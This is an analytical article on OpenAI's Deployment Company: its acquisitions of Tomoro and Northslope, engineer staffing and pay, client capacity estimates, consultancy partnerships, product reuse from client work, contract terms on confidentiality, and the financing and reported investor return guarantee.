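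Chatly's *OpenAI Launches OpenAI Deployment Company That Brings $4 Billion Push* reports that Tomoro built Supercell's in-game support agent in 12 weeks and that the agent serves 110 million users. The article is a weak source, and it calls Brad Lightcap OpenAI's chief operating officer, a post he had given up in April.

Even if the figures are right, 110 million is probably the number of players who could open the agent, which doesn't measure how well it answers them. If one player in a hundred asked one question a month, and the agent got 2% of the answers wrong, it would give 22,000 wrong answers a month. To show how well the agent works, Supercell would need to publish the share of questions the agent resolves without human help and how often players come back with the same complaint.

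The 12-week build would be fast, but a games company can safely move faster than a bank. A player who gets a wrong answer about a lost purchase is annoyed and writes again. At Morgan Stanley, a wrong answer could mislead an adviser about a client's money, so the bank spent months testing its assistant.

The second firm, Northslope, agreed to join in July. Axios described it as an applied AI firm whose founders came from Palantir, where Arnaud Fournier, the Deployment Company's chief technology officer, had also worked. OpenAI did not disclose the price, and this deal too needed regulatory approval.

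OpenAI does not appear to have announced that either purchase is complete. Tomoro's lawyers, Travers Smith, wrote about what the acquisition "will provide" but gave no closing date. In July 赵 described both firms as already acquired, but Axios had reported earlier that month that the Northslope deal was still awaiting approval.

The Tomoro deal had probably closed by 15 August. The Deployment Company had about 200 people by then, according to Ojstersek, which seems to be the latest public headcount. A three-month-old company could hardly have reached that number without Tomoro's 150, though the count may have included people who were still due to join.

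Northslope's position is less clear. Tomoro's staff would leave only about 50 places for borrowed engineers, new hires, managers and Northslope's people combined. OpenAI said at the launch that it would spend part of the $4 billion on buying firms, but no third acquisition seems to have followed by early December.

### Borrowed engineers and new hires

Buying firms is much faster than hiring engineers one at a time. OpenAI's internal FDE team has grown by about seven people a month since early 2025. At that rate, the Deployment Company would have needed 21 months to recruit as many people as Tomoro employed.

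The engineers on loan from the internal team are useful because they know how OpenAI chooses problems and tests systems, and whom to call in its research groups. If the internal team lent 20 engineers, the Deployment Company could put one in each of 20 teams and fill the other places with people from Tomoro or new hires. But those 20 would be a seventh of the internal team, which may be why the loans are temporary.

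OpenAI asked for at least seven years of full-stack experience in a San Francisco advert for its internal FDE team, meaning work on both the user interface and the servers and databases behind it. It preferred candidates who had worked with customers, and considered it a plus if they had founded a start-up or joined one early. Jarvis told Ojstersek that OpenAI also wants engineers who can identify the real problem and explain the solution so that everyone understands it.

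The pay reflects these demands. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE)*, an advert for a Seattle post that has since closed, offered $162,000 to $280,000 a year plus equity. In November 2025, OpenAI offered a manager of FDEs in New York a base salary of $345,000 plus equity. On top of salary, the employer pays for shares, benefits, travel and idle time between projects. If an engineer at the top of the Seattle range costs $600,000 a year in total, salary is less than half of that.

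Both adverts are for the internal team, and the Deployment Company may pay differently. The type of equity could matter as much as the salary. Shares in OpenAI, which hopes to list on the stock market, carry different risks and potential returns from shares in a subsidiary that sells engineers' time. An FDE on loan would want to know which shares they would get before agreeing to stay.

### Who runs the company

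OpenAI did not name a chief executive for the Deployment Company in its launch announcement. Chatly reported in May that Lightcap was overseeing the business and that Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, would lead its commercial operations.

Several executives around the Deployment Company have since changed. Fidji Simo, who had told Reuters in March that OpenAI was building a deployment arm, left in early July to focus on her health. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took over the revenue organisation. On 13 August OpenAI (2026) announced that Dali Rajic would replace Dresser as chief revenue officer. OpenAI told Fortune that its many leadership changes were similar to those at other fast-growing companies. It is unclear whether Rajic also took over Dresser's role at the Deployment Company.

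Two of the executives who had made the public case for deployment in the spring had left their posts by mid-August. The engineering side looks steadier, since Fournier and Jarvis were still explaining the work to journalists over the summer. The turnover would affect a client mainly through its contract. A bank that has an informal understanding with a sales executive about price or staffing should get it in writing, because the executive may well leave before the project ends.

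Fournier told The Decoder that the Deployment Company would be global, with "a key leadership presence in Europe". That fits the purchase of a British consultancy and Fournier's earlier job in the region.

### A team at work

According to Jarvis in 赵's account, the one to five FDEs on a client team may do anything from a proof of concept to full deployment, which is why some engagements last months and others years. At the bank in the loan-file example, a team of three might have one engineer sitting with the credit analysts and writing tests, another connecting the document store, and a third building the screens where officers approve memos. A single engineer could do all of this more slowly, but would have no colleague on site to check the code or take over during an illness.

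For engineers in Europe and the United States, spending about half their time on site can mean two or three weeks a month with a client. OpenAI would rather have an engineer spend two or three productive days on site than four or five less productive ones, and its clients are too spread out for engineers to be there constantly. Engineers need the other half of their time to build what the analysts asked for, so they can't use it for a second client.

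### How many clients 200 people can serve

Team size and headcount give a rough idea of how many clients the Deployment Company can serve at once. Suppose that 75% of its 200 people are engineers who work on client teams, and the rest are managers, recruiters, lawyers and other support staff. Suppose also that holidays, training and gaps between projects leave 80% of those engineers on a project at any time. With three engineers per client:

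200 × 0.75 × 0.80 ÷ 3 = 40 clients

Both percentages are guesses, but team size affects the answer more than either of them.

| People in the company | 1 engineer per client | 3 engineers per client | 5 engineers per client |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 120 clients | 40 clients | 24 clients |
| 500 | 300 clients | 100 clients | 60 clients |
| 1,000 | 600 clients | 200 clients | 120 clients |

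If the Deployment Company served 40 clients at a time and spent a year with each, it would need 50 years to reach the roughly 2,000 businesses that its partners sponsor. It would need 10,000 people to serve them all at once. OpenAI said in August that more than two million businesses use its products, so 40 clients would be one in 50,000.

These estimates assume that engineers leave when a system is finished. If maintaining each system took a quarter of one engineer's time, the first year's 40 systems would occupy 10 of the 120 available engineers in the second year. By the third year the same workforce could take on about 34 new clients instead of 40, and the number would keep falling. A large client may also want several workflows rebuilt at once, each with its own team.

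The Deployment Company can therefore work closely with a few dozen organisations, or perhaps a few hundred if it grows several times over. To reach the rest, OpenAI needs other firms to do the work, or software that clients can install without engineers.

### What the consultancies do

OpenAI has several overlapping arrangements with the large consultancies. Some of these firms own part of the Deployment Company, some belong to the Frontier Alliances, and some are in the $150 million partner network.

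| Firm | Investor in the Deployment Company | Frontier Alliances | Partner network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accenture | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Bain & Company | Yes | No | Yes |
| BCG | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Capgemini | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| McKinsey | Yes | Yes | Not named |

A firm marked "Not named" may still be a partner or part of the network, because OpenAI counted 19 partners in the Deployment Company but named only 15 at the launch, and 赵's list of firms in the network is also incomplete. Bain & Company is a separate firm from Bain Capital, the private equity investor.

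In principle, the consultants deal with the organisation and the FDEs with the technology. Vikas Taneja, who runs partnerships at BCG, said consultants are most useful for change management and other broad organisational problems. At the bank, consultants might work out how many credit analysts each branch needs once drafts arrive automatically, retrain the staff and persuade sceptical managers. The FDEs would build the system that produces the drafts.

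In practice the consultancies build systems too. McKinsey offers clients teams from QuantumBlack, its AI arm, and calls them "forward-deployed". It says they will create a "tight feedback loop" between client projects and OpenAI, much the same benefit OpenAI claims for its own engineers. In August IBM announced that its consulting business would use forward deployed engineers, apparently its own staff, trained by OpenAI (Greiner, 2026, *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services*).

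Because the two kinds of firm overlap so much, a client that hires both should settle in advance who does what. If the bank's drafting tool fails because the consultants wrote down an outdated lending rule and the FDEs coded it faithfully, each firm can blame the other. The contracts should specify who checks the rules and who pays to fix them.

Partners also let OpenAI reach far more clients for its money, because the consultancies already employ their own consultants and clients pay for their time. The $150 million is less than 4% of the Deployment Company's initial funding. According to 赵, Colleen Kapase, who runs OpenAI's partnerships, told the *Wall Street Journal* that turning models into business value takes a trusted network of partners. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reported that OpenAI had hired the head of Google Cloud's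 worldwide partner programmes, which suggests that it takes partnerships seriously.

Consultancies have other suppliers to please, which is a drawback for OpenAI. Fortune (2026) pointed out in February that the four firms in the Frontier Alliances were deeply involved with the software companies whose products OpenAI's platform could displace. Salesforce, Microsoft and ServiceNow are unlikely to welcome BCG and McKinsey promoting an alternative to senior executives. A consultant who also earns fees from installing Salesforce may recommend OpenAI for only part of the job. That could be good for the client, and it gives OpenAI a reason to keep its own engineers.

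### Access to boards

Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran thinks OpenAI needs the consultancies for more than the size of their workforce. According to 赵, he said AI laboratories lack access to boards and senior executives and can't discuss the transformation of a whole business with them in depth. OpenAI replied that it often talks to boards about AI strategy.

A bank's directors may be happy to hear from OpenAI about what models will do next year, but they also have to decide whether to close branches, how many analysts to keep and what to tell the regulator. An engineer who is excellent at connecting databases has no special standing on those decisions, but a consultancy that has advised the board for ten years probably has.

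OpenAI's client list is only weak evidence against Chandrasekaran. Morgan Stanley, BBVA and John Deere are all large companies whose executives supported the work, so OpenAI can get access to some boards. But Jarvis prefers problems that a client's leaders will back, so companies where OpenAI couldn't get senior support would seldom appear on the list, and we can't tell from it how often OpenAI fails.

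The objection is weaker for companies owned by private equity firms. An owner usually appoints directors, so TPG can raise the subject at a board meeting of a company it controls without a consultant's help. OpenAI also wrote in the launch announcement that these investors have experience running change programmes across their portfolios. Consultancies are more useful to OpenAI at large listed companies, which have no such owner but are the most likely to have problems worth tens of millions of dollars.

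### Why consultancies would fund a competitor

Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey invested in a business that could take their work. Axios wrote that the "generous" interpretation was that they wanted a closer view of OpenAI's plans, and the "more cynical" one was that they were helping to pay for their own replacement.

The generous explanation is incomplete, because a consultancy evidently doesn't have to buy shares to work closely with OpenAI. McKinsey and Capgemini were already working with OpenAI through the Frontier Alliances, and BCG and Accenture have the same kind of partnership without being named as investors. Shareholders may learn more than partners do, or learn it sooner, but neither OpenAI nor the three firms has said so.

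The Deployment Company's spending gives some support to the cynical explanation. Tomoro was a consultancy, so the three firms may have helped buy a competitor. For now, that competitor can serve only about 40 clients at a time, so it takes little work from firms that serve thousands, though it may take some of the most valuable projects. OpenAI wants it to keep growing.

The investment could also be a hedge. If clients start hiring the supplier's engineers instead of consultants, a consultancy loses fees, but its shares in the Deployment Company should gain value. The investors' reported guaranteed minimum return lowers the cost of this hedge. However, the three firms have not published the size of their stakes, and a small stake would offset little of the lost fees.

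A consultancy's partners might reasonably invest for all of these reasons at once. The projects that follow will reveal more than the investment does. If OpenAI regularly brings the three firms into the Deployment Company's engagements, their investment will have bought them a source of work. The cynical explanation will look right if the company's engineers start advising boards and running the retraining themselves.

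## How client work feeds OpenAI's products and models

OpenAI wants each client project to improve what it sells to everyone else. On its web page about the Deployment Company, OpenAI calls this cycle "build, prove, generalize". Engineers build a system for one client, prove it works in real use, and turn the parts other clients could need into a product. OpenAI names several results, including its Agents SDK toolkit, AI-assisted authoring systems and tools for measuring how reliable models are. Only the Agents SDK has a public history detailed enough to follow. It began with a customer-service project at Klarna.

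### From Klarna to the Agents SDK

Klarna's customer-service model of 2023 had to follow more than 400 policies, too many to write instructions for each by hand. According to ZenML, the solution was to parameterise the instructions and tools, which means writing a common pattern once and leaving blanks for the parts that vary. For example, a pattern for refunds might tell the model to check whether a purchase is less than X days old, use tool Y if it is, and pass the case to team Z if it isn't. For each new policy, someone only has to fill in X, Y and Z.

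Each type of request also got its own evaluation set, and the system grew from 20 policies to more than 400. These tests matter more when policies share patterns, because editing one pattern can change the answers under dozens of policies.

OpenAI turned the method into Swarm, its framework for networks of agents, and later published the code, partly because few people inside the company were interested. ZenML's *Forward Deployed Engineering Bringing Enterprise LLM Applications to Production* describes a low point after OpenAI's first developer conference in late 2023, when the company was concentrating on consumer products and Jarvis's group felt neglected. After its release, Swarm became popular on the code-sharing site GitHub. This showed some demand, but developers can bookmark a project there without using it.

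T-Mobile's customer-service project was a better test than Klarna's because it was "10x more complex" in the volume of requests and the number and difficulty of the policies. Swarm's basic parts still worked, with some extensions. Neither summary includes T-Mobile's results. Since both projects were in customer service, the second tested whether the method could handle a larger job, but not whether it suited other kinds of work.

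OpenAI's product team then built the Agents SDK. Swarm's documentation, as copied by the software index Ecosyste.ms, now describes Swarm as "experimental, educational" and directs users to the SDK as its replacement. The SDK was still under active development in spring 2026. codehalwell's third-party guide, *OpenAI Agents SDK (Python)*, lists four releases between 28 April and 2 May.

The next product did not last as long. On 6 October 2025, OpenAI launched AgentKit, a set of tools for building and testing agents, including Agent Builder, which let people arrange agents on a screen instead of in code. An update to OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) announced on 3 June 2026 that Agent Builder and the Evals testing platform would be unavailable from 30 November, less than 14 months after AgentKit's launch. ChatKit, AgentKit's tool for adding a chat window to an application, remains available,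 according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

OpenAI recommends the Agents SDK to customers who want to keep their workflows as code, and Workspace Agents in ChatGPT to those who prefer to describe a task in words. It also offers a guide to moving tests to Promptfoo, another tool. A developer who used Agent Builder for several clients wrote in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that running the replacement themselves would make the tool uneconomic.

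The Klarna method is therefore still in the toolkit for programmers, but its visual version is gone. This is evidence that client work can become a lasting product. But Jarvis was a solutions architect when the work began, about two years before OpenAI had an FDE team, and the idea nearly stalled because the product side wasn't interested.

### What reuse saves

Jarvis's team aims for about 20% of the custom work in a first engagement to be reusable, rising to about 50% after two or three more. OpenAI would then hand the solution to the part of its business that sells at scale. In late 2025 Jarvis said the team was "very much at the start of that journey" with most of its product ideas.

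To see what the target would mean for a fourth client, suppose a system takes three engineers a year to build from scratch, or 6,000 hours. Suppose also that adapting a reused part takes a fifth of the time needed to build it. If N is the hours from scratch, r the reusable share and a the cost of adapting, the hours needed are

H = N × (1 − r × (1 − a))

| Client | Reusable share | Engineering hours |
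| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0% | 6,000 |
| Second | 20% | 5,040 |
| Fourth | 50% | 3,600 |

The fourth system takes 2,400 fewer hours than the first. Someone also has to turn the custom code into parts that others can use. If that takes 4,000 hours, two clients at the 50% level save more time than it took. The 120 engineers that the Deployment Company might have on projects at any time could then build about 67 systems a year instead of 40.

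The calculation treats the 50% as a share of hours, but ZenML describes it as a share of components, and building components may be the easier part of the work. Building took six to eight weeks of the roughly 24-week Morgan Stanley project. If a second bank could reuse half of that work, it would save three or four weeks, or about 15% of the total. The bank's advisers would still need time to test the assistant, and the engineers would still have to work out what the bank's data means.

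Reusing work within a single client may be easier. Jarvis told Md Nur that a good first deployment leaves technical and organisational foundations that make the next one faster. If the bank has connected its document store and set up permissions for credit memos, a tool for daily risk reviews can use the same connections. The bank gets the full benefit, and none of its knowledge goes to a rival.

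### Reporting weaknesses to researchers

Client work can also improve the models. On the Japanese code-migration project, a model kept failing at certain COBOL-to-Java tasks. Jarvis told Ojstersek that in such cases the engineers tell OpenAI's researchers what kind of task fails and ask for more training data on it, rather than just forwarding the customer's exact problem.

Researchers can act on a precise description of a model's error without the client's code. Some COBOL programs, for example, let two fields share the same memory, which holds a date in one record and an amount in another. If a model often mistranslates these fields, researchers could write thousands of small programs that contain them, then run each program and its translation to check that the results match. They wouldn't know what programs to write from a vague report such as "The bank's payment system came out wrong."

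Coca-Cola's "Create Real Magic" campaign is an older example of client work that changed a model. ZenML reports that the project required tuning the image model DALL-E 3 before its release to produce good Christmas pictures and resist misuse. ZenML does not say whether other users benefited from the tuning.

There is less public evidence for the research route than for the product route. Jarvis described what the engineers asked for in the COBOL case, but did not say whether a later model made fewer of the mistakes. OpenAI could test this by running the old and new models on the same set of translation tasks, including some that the researchers had not seen.

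Whether the route works matters increasingly to clients, because OpenAI is closing one of the ways they could fix weaknesses themselves. In May 2026, it stopped accepting new customers for self-serve *fine-tuning*, which gives a model extra training on examples from a specialised field. Active customers can't start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Jarvis had predicted that 2026 might be the year companies fine-tuned models. A chipmaker whose debugging agent keeps making the same error will now depend more on OpenAI's own training, unless it can negotiate a special arrangement.

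### What OpenAI may keep

An engineer who spends months at a bank sees confidential files, hears how experienced staff make decisions, and learns techniques that would work at any lender. OpenAI's published terms treat these three kinds of knowledge differently. The table shows how the standard services agreement that OpenAI issued in May 2025 applies to the bank in the loan-file example.

| What the engineer sees or makes | Example at the bank | What the agreement provides |
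| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs and outputs of the model | Loan files and draft memos | The client owns them, and OpenAI may not use them to improve its services unless the client explicitly agrees |
| Other confidential information | A lending rule that an analyst explains over lunch | OpenAI may use it only to carry out the contract |
| Feedback on OpenAI's services | A complaint that the model misreads scanned tables | OpenAI may use it freely and without payment |
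| General method | Checking each file for missing documents before drafting | No specific clause |
| The engineers' own code | The connection to the document store | No specific clause |

The ban on using inputs and outputs to "develop or improve the Services" should cover training a general model on the bank's loan files. OpenAI's version for US government customers, approved in April 2026, more explicitly prohibits training any model on client content, except for the client's sole benefit. It also prohibits using the content "otherwise for commercial advantage". A private client could ask for the same wording.

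Feedback on a model can be hard to separate from a client's secrets. Suppose a bank analyst tells an engineer that the model misreads the tables the bank uses to spot borrowers who are about to default. The misreading is feedback, but the bank's method for spotting those borrowers is confidential. The engineer has to separate the two before reporting the fault, probably without a lawyer present.

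Ownership of the code is also unclear. If an engineer generates it with Codex through the bank's account, it is probably output, which the bank owns. If OpenAI supplies a ready-made module, section 10 of OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, may apply. Under that section, a client licenses but does not own software it installs on its own systems, may not modify it, and must delete it when the contract ends. Code an engineer writes by hand for one client doesn't clearly fit either category. If it counted as licensed software, the bank's staff could not legally change it after the handover, which would defeat the purpose of handing it over.

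An FDE engagement may well have its own contract that settles who owns the custom code, the tests and the labelled cases. OpenAI does not appear to have published such a contract, but under the standard agreement a signed order form overrides the general terms. A client should therefore specify ownership in the order form.

### Could know-how reach a competitor?

Some of what is learned at one client will almost certainly be reused at others, because the reuse target depends on it. When the fourth bank's system takes 3,600 hours instead of 6,000, the difference comes from work done at the first three. Those banks should get a head start, and perhaps a lower price for going first, but they can't expect a technique such as checking for missing documents to stay secret.

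Engineers may carry specific knowledge from one client to a rival. For example, a bank may have learned from years of losses that restaurants with two late tax payments usually default. An engineer who later works for a rival bank might suggest testing for late tax payments without remembering where the idea came from. The agreement forbids this use of confidential information but allows OpenAI to use anything it developed independently. The first bank would find it very hard to prove that the idea came from its confidential information.

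Even if the bank could recover damages, it might not recover much. The agreement limits OpenAI's liability to what the client paid in the previous twelve months, except in cases such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Under this cap, if the bank had paid $5 million in that period and lost $30 million of business, it could recover at most $5 million. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary of more recent terms, describes a similar cap.

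The May 2025 agreement also does not list confidentiality among the clauses that survive the end of the contract, though the government version does. Later commercial terms may have changed this, and trade secret law could still protect the bank. Still, a client should ask for a confidentiality clause that lasts after the engineers leave, because that is when they are most likely to start work for a rival.

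OpenAI's rules for subcontractors protect OpenAI from conflicts of interest more than they protect its clients. Under its *Professional services security measures*, issued in June 2026, a subcontractor's staff need OpenAI's written approval to do similar work for another AI laboratory at the same time, but there is no matching restriction on working for two competing banks. The rules do keep client data inside the client's own systems unless the client approves a transfer in writing. They also require subcontractors to follow any extra policies that the client has imposed on OpenAI, so a bank could demand a gap of, say, a year before anyone on its project works for a direct competitor. The document covers subcontractors, and OpenAI has not said whether the Deployment Company's own engineers work under similar rules.

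According to Parekh, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has warned that AI laboratories are absorbing their clients' data and intellectual property and will eventually compete with those clients. Karp has an interest in saying so because Palantir sells a rival service, and Palantir itself built Foundry partly from custom work for its customers. The warning could still be right, since an AI laboratory whose agents can review loans could one day sell credit assessments directly.

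In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system meant to detect misuse without retaining customers' data. This should reassure a bank that worries about its prompts being stored on OpenAI's servers, but it doesn't affect what an engineer remembers from working there.

### The loop across two companies

On paper, OpenAI and the Deployment Company can easily share lessons from client work. OpenAI's agreement allows it to share confidential information with affiliates that need to know it, and a company that OpenAI controls is an affiliate. OpenAI also enters into its standard data-processing terms on behalf of its affiliates.

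Owning shares does not by itself give the outside investors such a right. But clients may wonder what the investors learn, because McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini advise many competing businesses, and BBVA is a bank. Another Spanish bank would want to know whether BBVA could see reports on the Deployment Company's projects. OpenAI has not published the investors' information rights, so the bank would have to ask.

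Incentives are a bigger problem for the loop. Suppose a Deployment Company engineer, who costs $300 an hour, spends 200 hours documenting a model's weakness for OpenAI's researchers. The Deployment Company bears the $60,000 cost, but OpenAI gets most of the gain from a better model. Unless OpenAI pays for the time, the Deployment Company's outside investors are subsidising its research. They gain much more directly when the engineer spends those hours on a connector the company can reuse for its next client. The Deployment Company is therefore likely to build a good toolkit of its own, but OpenAI may have to insist on the research reports or pay for them.

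Jarvis has seen consulting firms try to become product companies and fail because they kept going back to services for the income. The Deployment Company is at greater risk of this than OpenAI's internal team because it has to earn its money from client work.

It will also matter whether staff move between the two companies. Orosz defines an FDE as someone who alternates between customers' teams and the supplier's core product teams. Palantir's engineers did this when they moved back to build Foundry. Engineers on loan from OpenAI can do the same, but those who came from Tomoro have never worked in OpenAI's product teams and may not know whom to contact there. They could report faults through the internal team, though reports tend to lose detail each time someone passes them on.

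One advantage the Deployment Company has over the smaller internal team is that it will work with many more clients. If a model misreads scanned tables at one bank, the cause may be a bad scanner. If it misreads them at 15 out of 40 clients, researchers know the fault is common and worth fixing. The internal team would take much longer to find that out.

It is too early to tell how well the arrangement works. The method from Klarna took about two years to become the Agents SDK, and the Deployment Company is only seven months old. OpenAI does not appear to have named any product or model improvement that came from the Deployment Company's work.

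## From selling model access to selling integration

While OpenAI waits for client work to improve its products, the Deployment Company has to earn money from the work itself. OpenAI built its business on model access, but selling engineers' work has very different costs and risks. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*, describes the company's second acquisition as a bet that helping businesses use AI "beats better models". But the Deployment Company also helps sell the models, because a bank whose loan system runs on them keeps paying for them after the engineers leave. Whether an engagement makes money may depend on those later payments.

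### What each business sells

| | Model access | Integration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the client buys | Subscriptions, or model use priced by the amount of text | A working system inside one or more workflows |
| What one more client costs the supplier | Computing, with some sales and support | Several engineers for months, then computing once the system runs |
| What limits growth | Demand and computing capacity | The number of good engineers |
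| Who loses money if the project fails | Mostly the client | Depends on the contract |

If the bank in the loan-file example buys 1,000 subscriptions and its analysts ignore them, the bank has wasted its money. OpenAI keeps the payments and loses only the renewal.

When a company sells integration, the contract determines who bears the loss if a project runs late or fails. Suppose a job planned for nine months takes three engineers 15 months, and each engineer costs the supplier $500,000 a year. The delay adds $750,000 in costs, which the supplier absorbs under a fixed fee but passes on to the client under a daily rate. If the client pays only for results, the supplier absorbs the cost of the delay and also loses its fee if the system never works. OpenAI did not say in its launch announcement which kind of contract the Deployment Company uses.

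OpenAI gave no prices there either. The Information reported in mid-2025 that OpenAI was charging at least $10 million for customised models and applications, which gives some idea of the scale. That was a year before the Deployment Company existed, so the figure is a poor guide to what a mid-sized client would pay now. A price that high fits Jarvis's preference for very valuable problems, but the Deployment Company will need to charge less if it wants to serve the smaller businesses its investors own.

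### What one engagement earns

The profit on an engagement, for OpenAI and the Deployment Company together, is

Profit = F + m × t − n × d × c

F is the fee, m is the yearly margin on the client's model use (what the client pays minus the cost of running the model), and t is the number of years the client uses the system. The last term is the cost of n engineers working for d years at c per engineer per year.

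In an invented example, three engineers work for nine months at $500,000 a year each:

3 × 0.75 × $500,000 = $1.125 million

If the client pays $800,000, the supplier has lost $325,000 by the time the engineers leave. If the client's model use then earns the supplier a margin of $500,000 a year, the supplier recovers that loss in about eight months, or 17 months after the engineers arrived. After four years of use, the supplier is about $1.7 million ahead on the engagement.

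The result changes a good deal with modest changes in the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Engineers' cost | Gap after the fee | Time for model use to close it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $1.125m | $325,000 | 8 months |
| An engineer costs $600,000 a year | $1.35m | $550,000 | 13 months |
| The work takes 12 months | $1.5m | $700,000 | 17 months |
| Unpaid maintenance takes a quarter of one engineer's time | $1.125m | $325,000 | 10 months |
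| The margin on model use is $200,000 a year | $1.125m | $325,000 | 20 months |
| Reused parts cut the engineers' time by 40% | $675,000 | None | At once |

If OpenAI met its reuse target, a fourth similar client would produce roughly the result in the last row. A $10 million fee would also close the gap and leave a profit of almost $9 million before any model use.

Failures cost more than any of these changes. If a system never reaches production, the client has little reason to pay for model use, and the gap stays open. If one engagement in three fails this way, the two successes have to cover all three gaps, a total of $975,000, which takes about a year instead of eight months. The supplier therefore has a strong reason to choose clients carefully and test early, even if the client has agreed to pay the full fee.

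The formula also combines the finances of two companies with different owners. If the client buys model access from OpenAI, as it would under OpenAI's ordinary terms, OpenAI collects the $500,000 a year and the Deployment Company takes the $325,000 loss. The agreement between the two companies may well provide for sharing the revenue, but OpenAI has not published the agreement. An outside investor would worry about that, because OpenAI controls both companies.

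### The investors' terms

Cooley, OpenAI's law firm, calls the new company a "private-equity backed joint venture" in *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro*. Axios reported that the company raised $4 billion at a valuation of $10 billion before the new money, or $14 billion with it. OpenAI is contributing up to $1.5 billion, with $500 million at the start and an option to add $1 billion later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo*, which relayed a *Financial Times* report in April.

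OpenAI also holds super-voting shares, which carry more votes than other shares, so it can outvote the investors on matters such as prices or which clients to take. Some investors may have board seats, but sources cited in a Reuters report, published in Khaleej Times as *OpenAI sweetens private equity pitch amid enterprise turf war with Anthropic* (2026), expected only the lead partners to get them.

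In exchange, OpenAI reportedly guaranteed the investors a minimum return of 17.5% a year for five years, and they accepted a cap on their profits. Private Equity Wire's *OpenAI offers enhanced terms to private equity in enterprise AI push* describes the stakes as preferred equity, a type of share whose holders get paid before ordinary shareholders. Reuters' sources said that 17.5% was significantly higher than such shares usually pay and that Anthropic had offered no guarantee for its own venture.

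In its launch announcement, OpenAI mentioned its majority ownership, its control and the $4 billion, but not the guarantee or the cap. The evidence for the guarantee is still fairly good. Reuters cited two people in March, the *Financial Times* reported it in April and Axios repeated it in May, though all three may have relied on some of the same people. None of the companies involved had commented to Reuters when Quartz published its account in April.

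Public statements by TPG, the lead investor, are consistent with a guarantee but don't confirm one. In May, TPG (2026) told its shareholders that about two-thirds of the investments in its two latest main buyout funds were corporate partnerships or carve-outs with "meaningful downside protections", in some cases including minimum returns. In August, TPG (2026) said it was excited about "the structure" of its investment in the Deployment Company but didn't describe that structure.

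### How much OpenAI could owe

The size of the promise depends on whether the 17.5% compounds. If investors paid in $4 billion at once, the amounts owed after five years, including the original $4 billion, would be:

Without compounding: $4bn × (1 + 5 × 0.175) = $7.5bn

With compounding: $4bn × 1.175^5 ≈ $9.0bn

The reports offer slightly more support for the lower figure. The Next Web put OpenAI's exposure at up to $700 million a year, which is 17.5% of $4 billion with no compounding. But this was its own calculation, and none of the reports gives the contract's rule for unpaid returns. Nothing is left to compound if the company pays investors $700 million in cash every year, but compounding would be normal for preferred shares if it pays nothing until the fifth year. A young company that wants to spend its money on engineers and acquisitions is more likely to delay payment, so the $9.0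 billion reading remains quite possible.

The investors may not have paid the full $4 billion at the start. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) describes them as putting it in over a "five-year window", whereas OpenAI called it "initial investment". TPG said the partners had "committed" the money, a word investment firms often use for sums they will pay when asked. TPG also counted OpenAI among those partners. If OpenAI's $500 million is part of the $4 billion, the outside investors are contributing about $3.5 billion.

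| Money from outside investors | Owed without compounding | Owed with compounding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $4bn at the start | $7.5bn | $9.0bn |
| $3.5bn at the start | $6.6bn | $7.8bn |
| $800m at the start of each year | $6.1bn | $6.7bn |

OpenAI would not necessarily pay these sums itself. By The Next Web's account, the guarantee is a floor, and OpenAI covers the shortfall if the Deployment Company does badly. Suppose the outside investors own four-fourteenths of the company, the floor is $7.5 billion, and the cap, which the reports do not give, is $12 billion. If someone bought the whole company after five years, they would divide the price like this:

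| Sale price | Investors receive | OpenAI adds | OpenAI keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $4bn | $7.5bn | $3.5bn | Nothing |
| $14bn | $7.5bn | Nothing | $6.5bn |
| $30bn | $8.6bn | Nothing | $21.4bn |
| $60bn | $12bn | Nothing | $48bn |

Because the investors get paid first, the company could lose almost half of its $14 billion valuation before OpenAI had to add cash. OpenAI would still bear the loss, because its own share would shrink to nothing before that point. If the company succeeded spectacularly, a cap would leave the investors with less than a traditional structure would, although The Next Web wrote the opposite in May. In the last row, ordinary shares would have given them $17 billion.

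The Deployment Company can't meet the $700 million return floor from fees at its present size. It has about 120 engineers on projects, and if each engagement takes three of them nine months, it could complete about 53 a year. At $800,000 each, those engagements would bring in $43 million before salaries. Even at $10 million each, they would bring in $530 million, which is still below the floor. The investors are relying on the company to grow many times over, or on OpenAI to pay.

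OpenAI can probably afford the annual payment of $700 million, but it would have to borrow or raise more money to do so. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025. The payment is about 3% of that loss. The guarantee depends on OpenAI's access to new capital, which became a little less certain in the autumn. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI reduced its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it expected.

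A securities filing could settle many of these questions. In June OpenAI confidentially submitted an S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). OpenAI does not appear to have released it, and has since moved the listing to the first half of 2027. The public version should show how OpenAI accounts for the guarantee. The Next Web warned that regulators might treat such a guarantee as debt. If OpenAI's accountants did the same, the obligation would appear among its liabilities. The most useful figures would be the Deployment Company's revenue and the number of clients that keep using their systems after the engineers leave, though OpenAI may not have to report either separately.

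### Portfolio companies as customers

These investors give OpenAI money and a quicker route to the roughly 2,000 businesses that its partners sponsor. Private equity firms buy companies, try to make them more profitable, and sell them after several years.

The planned sale gives the owner a strong reason to listen. Suppose a new system saves a company $3 million a year but costs $1 million of that in model use. If buyers pay 12 times yearly profit for companies of this kind, the net saving of $2 million adds $24 million to the sale price, far more than a one-time fee of $800,000.

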